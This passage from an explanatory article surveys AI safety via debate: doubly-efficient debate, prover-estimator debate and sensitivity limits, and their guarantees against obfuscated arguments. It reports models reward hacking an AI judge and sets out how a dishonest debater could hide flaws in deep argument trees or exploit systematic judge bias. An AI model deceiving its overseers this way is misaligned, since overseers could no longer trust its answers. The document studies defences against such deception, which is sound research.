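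Two more projects report that debate helps when judges are easy to fool. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models trained only to please an AI judge on maths problems became more accurate at first and then less accurate, while the judge's approval kept rising. Training through debate reduced this problem. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that extra rounds of debate made judges harder to exploit on programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs. But when a wrong answer survives a debate, these measures can't show whether the judge ignored a good objection or the critic was unable to find the mistake.

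A direct test would have one model defend wrong answers with deep trees and record how often an equally capable opponent reached a false leaf. It would also need honest trees of the same size, to see whether judges could tell them from the dishonest ones. Researchers would also have to find out whether the defending model could locate the flaw in its tree. If it could, questioning a saved copy of the model might expose the flaw, but this wouldn't work for a tree like Alice's.

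## Debate rules that do not require finding the flaw

Bob loses the debate over Alice's tree because he has to find one false leaf among 1,024 and nobody knows where it is. Since 2023, researchers have designed debate rules meant to protect him from this tactic. Each set of rules involves a trade-off to obtain a mathematical guarantee.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, did away with splitting altogether. The debate has three steps:

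1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice wins.

One example is an AI model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right. But experts can't read every draft the model produces in training. Under these rules, a person checks only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

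The judge's work stays constant. If a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The 2018 PSPACE result required the honest debater to have unlimited computing power too.

Bob can always find a wrong step by repeating the work in the written argument. This defeats the trick with RSA-2048, because to defend the claim that the number is prime, Alice would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which no computer can do. An honest debater who says the number is composite only has to write out the few thousand multiplications of the Fermat test.

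Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions on which people don't always give the same answer. At each step that depends on such a question, Alice predicts how likely a person is to say yes, and the two debaters settle the answer by a joint random draw with that probability. Bob can challenge any prediction, and the judge then tests it by collecting several human answers. The researchers had software check a formal proof of this version's main theorem.

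The drawback is that the readable argument may be far longer than the reasoning the AI system used. A follow-up essay, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains that, under a common assumption in computer science, the readable version is at most polynomially longer. That can still be much too long. If the system needs a million steps and the readable version needs the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps. A model may also answer from a rule of thumb it learned in training, and a readable defence of that rule could be as long as the training data.

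Splitting the argument into two stages would reduce how much Alice has to write. Suppose her own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps. If she writes her own 1,000 steps and then explains only the one Bob picks, she writes 2,000. But Bob may be unable to check her steps until she explains them. In that case he can't tell which one to pick, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments again.

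### Problems with a planted solution

The essay suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can do what her argument assumes she can. In the RSA-2048 debate, she claims to know that each range of numbers contains no factor. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen, gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice, and asks which ranges contain a factor. He knows the answer, and the copy can't work it out. If the copy fails, Alice probably had no basis for her claims about the original number either.

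Under the proposed rules, Bob may set such a challenge before he attacks a step of Alice's argument. If the copy answers correctly, he has to go back to her argument. If it fails, he can move the debate to his own problem, where he knows which claim is false.

This works only if Bob can make problems with a known solution and Alice can't distinguish them from the real ones. If his primes differ recognisably from those behind the original number, she could admit ignorance only on the planted problems. In the school meals debate, he would have to invent attendance records that look entirely real.

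For some problems, nobody knows how to plant a solution. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. Suppose one part of an argument asks for an addition to a given text that makes the hash all zeros. Finding any text whose hash is all zeros is extremely hard, so Bob can't produce a solved example. If he could choose the target string, he could pick the addition first, compute the hash, and use the result as the target.

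The essay also describes a more general recipe that fails. Bob picks a problem and a possible solution at random and, if the solution fails the test, reverses the test so that it passes. The trouble is that reversing a question can make it much harder. Finding a route of at most a given length through a network is easy, but no efficient method is known for finding a route longer than that length that visits no point twice, so honest debaters couldn't answer the reversed question either.

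A commenter on the essay asked why the copy couldn't reply "I don't know". The researchers replied that such answers count against Alice only if the planted problems are about as hard as the original, and that they had no useful way to state this formally. They said a protocol with better properties was coming soon.

### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published rules for a debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Bob estimates how likely Alice's claims are to be true instead of attacking her argument, and she has to show where his estimates are wrong.

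1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false parts. A trusted random draw picks one combination. The combination rule then turns it into a result, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
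4. If Alice said "too low", Bob pays her the result minus his earlier probability. If she said "too high", he pays her the opposite amount. (A negative payment means that she pays him.)
5. Alice picks a part. Bob's overall probability for that part becomes the new figure for her to dispute, and the debate continues until it reaches a leaf. The judge's ruling on the leaf then replaces the random draw.

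Alice also gets a bonus if a random draw based on Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. In the corrected version of the rules, the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ is the sensitivity the rules allow.

Step 4 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gives the school meals report a 30% chance of being right, but his probabilities for the parts imply 80%. If Alice has said "too low", she gains an average of 0.5 times the stake for that round.

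Suppose Alice defends a claim that is true only if all ten of its parts are true. Exactly one part is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and gives 10% to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one part is false. His estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from step 4, and she also misses the bonus. She has to pick one part, which Bob considers 90% likely to be true, and the judge rules on it.

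| Alice says Bob's 90% is | If the part is true (90% of cases) | If the part is false (10% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | gains 0.1 | loses 0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | loses 0.1 | gains 0.9 | 0 |

With q parts, saying "too low" gains 1/q with probability 1 − 1/q and loses 1 − 1/q with probability 1/q, so the average gain is zero for any q. If Alice hides the flaw one level deeper, Bob's estimate for a true part is off by only 1/q². In her tree of 1,024 leaves, it is off by about 0.001.

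Bob gets this result without finding the false part. If Alice knew where it was, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.9. But the rules assume both sides have similar abilities, so Bob could also have found it and lowered his estimate.

The example also shows why Bob has to estimate combinations. If he only gave each part a separate 90% chance of being true, and the draws were independent, all ten would come out true 35% of the time. This would contradict his claim that the whole is certainly false, and Alice could collect 0.35 by saying "too low".

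### What the prover can earn

In a debate with d levels, if Alice answers everything correctly and each of her splits has a sensitivity of at most ρ, she is guaranteed an average payment of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she is right about only a share c of the main questions, Bob has a computationally feasible strategy that limits her average payment to about c/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin of error.

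With three levels and a ρ of 4, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or 0.0039. If she answers 70% of the questions correctly, she earns at most 0.0027 plus the margin. A developer could therefore use what she earns on average to check whether training has succeeded. The gap is small, so the margin has to be small, and halving the margin quadruples Bob's work.

The result applies to averages over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a wrong answer to a particular question, as long as such answers are rare. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so he has to adapt whenever she changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice.

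### The corrected definition of stability

The researchers corrected their main theorem in July 2026. Their old definition of a stable split covered only estimates that were nearly right about each part, given any answers to the earlier parts. It left out estimates that were nearly right overall but whose errors were linked.

Suppose a claim needs a majority of its five parts to be true, and all five are true. Bob could doubt them in two ways.

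| Bob's estimates | Chance that a given part is false | Chance that the whole is false |
|---|---|---|
| The parts fail independently | 1% | 0.001% |
| The parts all fail together | 1% | 1% |

In the second row, Bob moves his estimate for the whole a thousand times as far. Alice can't penalize him any more for it, because his overall estimate for each part is still off by only one percentage point. The old definition considered only cases like the first row, so it didn't apply to the second, where Bob is badly wrong about the remaining parts once the first has come out false.

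The new definition allows any links between errors, which makes it the same as a limit on ρ. A reader had pointed out that the first version required the error in the whole to be smaller than the largest error in the parts, which excludes proofs and other chains where every step matters. The corrected version lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level of the tree, and the rising stakes compensate for this. However, Alice's guaranteed payment shrinks by the same factor with each level.

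### The cost of estimating

Bob has to consider 2^q combinations for a split into q parts, and the computation he needs grows at least with the square of that number. Ten parts give 1,024 combinations, so his computation includes a factor of about a million. The 99 papers in the earlier example give more than 10²⁹ combinations. The protocol is therefore practical only if each split has few parts.

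The theorem also proves only that a good Bob exists. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination the same probability. Whenever a test built from Alice's own abilities can distinguish his estimates from the truth, the estimates are adjusted, until no such test remains. The number of adjustments is limited, so the final Bob does not need too much computation. But every adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that need debate. Developers would have to find a similar Bob by ordinary training. The small models that Guan and Hou trained under these rules barely learned the task, and it is unclear how much better larger ones would do.

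### Why stability matters for usefulness

Alice needs stable splits to be rewarded properly for a true claim. Suppose she splits a claim into 20 necessary parts, each of those into 20 more, and each of those into 20 leaves, and knows that every part is true. Bob dishonestly gives the claim a probability of 0 of being true and divides the supposed error evenly among the parts. He gives each part at the first level a 1 in 20 chance of being false, each part at the second level 1 in 400, and each leaf 1 in 8,000. His estimates are consistent at every level, so Alice gets no reward until the judge confirms a leaf, when she gains 1/8,000.

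If the stakes are set for a ρ of 4, an honest Bob would have paid her 1/256. Bob's few mild doubts have reduced her payment for a true claim by a factor of about 31. She may learn to avoid claims that need such arguments, or the developer may be unable to tell those claims from false ones.

But an unstable split doesn't help her defend a false claim, because Bob can always spread his doubts in the same way. So instability means the developer gets fewer useful answers, but it doesn't reward false ones.

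This reassurance has an exception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an overseer can make an argument stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If most of the studies behind a claim share a false assumption, Alice could win by truthfully reporting what they found. The judge would have to assess independence herself, or the debaters would have to argue about it.

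### Rejecting sensitive splits

Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems with simpler rules. All parties agree on a combination rule, a number of levels d and a limit on ρ. Alice then answers the main question, and each level goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim and answers every part. Her answers must combine to the answer she gave for the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob works out the sensitivity of the split for those answers. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
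3. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, using the weights from the dual linear program, and the debate moves to that part.

After d levels, the judge rules on the part they have reached. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

If her answer to the main question is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), where ρ is now the agreed limit. The proof extends the earlier result for a single random check. If she is wrong about the current claim, correcting her wrong answers to its parts would change the result, so those parts form a flipping group. Since the split passed the check, Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. With probability at least (1/ρ)^d, the debate reaches a leaf that she answered wrongly after d levels, unless she has already lost by breaking a rule.

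An honest Alice always wins, provided that she can find splits within the limit and answer all their parts.

In the example of 99 papers, suppose Alice claims at each of three levels that 66 of the 99 parts are true. Each split has a sensitivity just under 4, so it is within a limit of 4. A false claim then loses at least one run in 64 on average.

| Parts claimed true at each of three levels | Chance that one run catches a false claim | Runs needed for a 99% chance |
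|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | at least 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99, if the limit were 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |

The full tree has 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 leaves. With 66 of 99 parts, the judge needs to rule on only 293. Alice does more work than the judge because she has to answer 99 parts at each level, which comes to about 87,000 answers over 293 runs.

Under these rules, honesty is each side's best strategy no matter how the other side plays. This guarantee applies to every question, whereas prover-estimator debate gives a guarantee only on average. Bob doesn't need to know whether any part is true, and for a simple rule such as a majority vote, a short program could replace him. More complicated rules may be harder for him because a split into q parts can have almost 2^q flipping groups.

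### The factoring argument again

Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime and splits the claim into 99 parts, one for each range of possible factors. All 99 parts have to be true, so ρ is 99 and she loses immediately under a limit of 4.

She could instead split the range in two each time. Each split then has a sensitivity of only 2 and passes the check, but the debate needs many more levels. With 99 possible factors, it takes seven levels to get down to single numbers, so Bob's guaranteed chance of reaching the flaw is 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128, which is slightly worse than picking one of the 99 at random. For RSA-2048, it takes about 1,024 levels and the chance is around 1 in 10³⁰⁸, so halving is no better than a full search.

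Rules that limit sensitivity therefore have to limit depth too. If they allow three levels and a ρ of 4, Alice can divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into at most 64 ranges. Each range still contains about 10³⁰⁶ numbers, so no judge could rule on it directly.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument has to be small or robust before an overseer can trust it, and the number ρ^d captures both conditions. If every leaf must be true and each level splits a claim into ρ parts, ρ^d is the number of leaves, so it is low only for a small argument. If an argument has much more support than it needs, ρ^d can be low even when the tree is huge. The honest case against RSA-2048 is small in this sense, because the few thousand multiplications of the Fermat test take about 12 levels of halving, which gives a ρ^d of 4,096.

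### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose every split in a tree of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ, given the right answers. Then any method that reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the answers at the leaves, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human rulings. This holds even if the judge sees the whole tree and an honest Bob advises her.

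In the example of 99 papers, the exact sensitivity is 66/17, because 17 of the 66 supporting papers would have to be wrong for the overall answer to be wrong. A judge who checks one paper has at most a 17 in 66 chance of finding a wrong one in the worst case, since the wrong papers could be any of the 66. Each further level multiplies her chance by 17/66. If two thirds of the parts have the same answer at every split, a three-level tree requires at least 58 rulings for 99% reliability. The protocol needs up to 293, so better rules could reduce the number by a factor of about five at most.

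The proof assumes that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for a ruling, and that a ruling on one leaf reveals nothing about the others. If all the leaves were the same question, a single ruling would settle them all. Real leaves may be partly related. For example, if three papers use the same survey, a ruling on the survey gives some information about all three.

A checker can verify some calculations much more efficiently by using their code. If a problem is defined entirely in mathematics, a proof can be rewritten so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives some evidence about whether it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that such results fail once a calculation includes questions to a source whose inner workings are unknown, such as a person. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could use these methods on human judgement, because this would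 require something like reading its code.

They leave open whether another assumption could replace it. According to their paper, Chen, Kalai and Xi showed in 2026 that one AI system can prove its results to a judge without an opponent if the judge's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, but there is no obvious reason why human answers would. Another possibility is to use what Bob knows. The protocol assumes he can only sample at random, but a real opponent might often have a good idea where the flaw is.

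### What the guarantees assume

The protocols differ mainly in what they ask of the debaters.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice writes | The whole argument | One path through the tree | One path through the tree |
| What Bob does | Finds the wrong step | Estimates probabilities | Checks ρ and picks at random |
| Bob's abilities | Enough to repeat the work | Similar to Alice's | Enough to work out ρ and the weights |
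| Guarantee | For each question | On average | For each question |
| True claims it can't handle | Those whose full argument is too long to write | Those without stable splits | Those without stable splits |

All of them need a correct combination rule or, in doubly-efficient debate, correct instructions for checking the argument. The first step of the proof for the sensitivity limit depends on this. For example, if the school meals tree is missing a leaf, extra runs won't help Bob.

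The judge also has to be right about the leaves. Suppose she wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, at random. Over 293 runs, an honest Alice would lose at least once about 95% of the time, so a single loss wouldn't prove Alice wrong. The overseer would have to compare loss rates instead. If the judge also misses 1% of false leaves, an honest Alice loses 1% of her runs and a dishonest one loses at least 2.5%. Distinguishing them with 99% confidence takes about 1,500 runs.

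Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. A reader of the 2025 paper asked what would happen if people always found negatively worded claims less believable. Alice chooses the wording and the parts, so she could force Bob to contradict either the judge or himself. The reply conceded that systematic bias could defeat even a process that visited every branch of the tree, and called this a big issue. It mentioned automated safety research as a particular concern because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

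Finally, an honest Alice must be able to answer every part of her own splits. For the 99 papers, this means judging each one correctly at every level. An expert who relies on experience may not be able to do this.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. Another reader asked what stops her from hiding a flaw that only she can see. The researchers replied that they had in mind an Alice and Bob who are copies of the same model or very similar models, and that the guarantee wouldn't hold if Alice were much stronger.

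### Whether this solves the problem

Barnes admired the formal work in the 2025 paper, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on splitting. An overseer could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the hard part was doing this without also losing the long, honest arguments that look the same. She called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. The corrected version keeps the title, though its abstract describes only a way to mitigate the problem.

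Her objection also applies to the later protocol. A limit on ρ rules out an obfuscated argument and an equally sensitive honest one for the same reason. The proofs do show that an honest opponent no longer has to solve an impossible problem to avoid losing. They also establish exactly which honest arguments can still succeed, so researchers can now ask how many real questions have such arguments.

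Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. Second, a future protocol might detect when the debaters could tell which branch contained a flaw if there was one. Such a protocol would allow long, sensitive arguments in fields where the debaters understand the structure well, as mathematicians do when they can quickly see that a proposed lemma is false.

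Some simple questions have no obvious stable argument. One reader's example is whether the largest person in the world is a man. If the estimated probability that a random man is larger than a random woman moves from slightly above 50% to slightly below, the answer changes from almost certainly yes to almost certainly no.

In reply to Barnes, the researchers agreed that the field needed more experiments with people and larger sets of test questions, since most later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with the debates. She also wanted debate to count as successful only if it reaches the right answer very reliably, a higher standard than beating some baseline, which is all that many studies test.

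In one test suggested in the discussion, debaters argue about whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't show the judge which one the textbook uses. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural, as an experienced researcher would when giving advice. Whoever suggested the test wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence for such a judgement.
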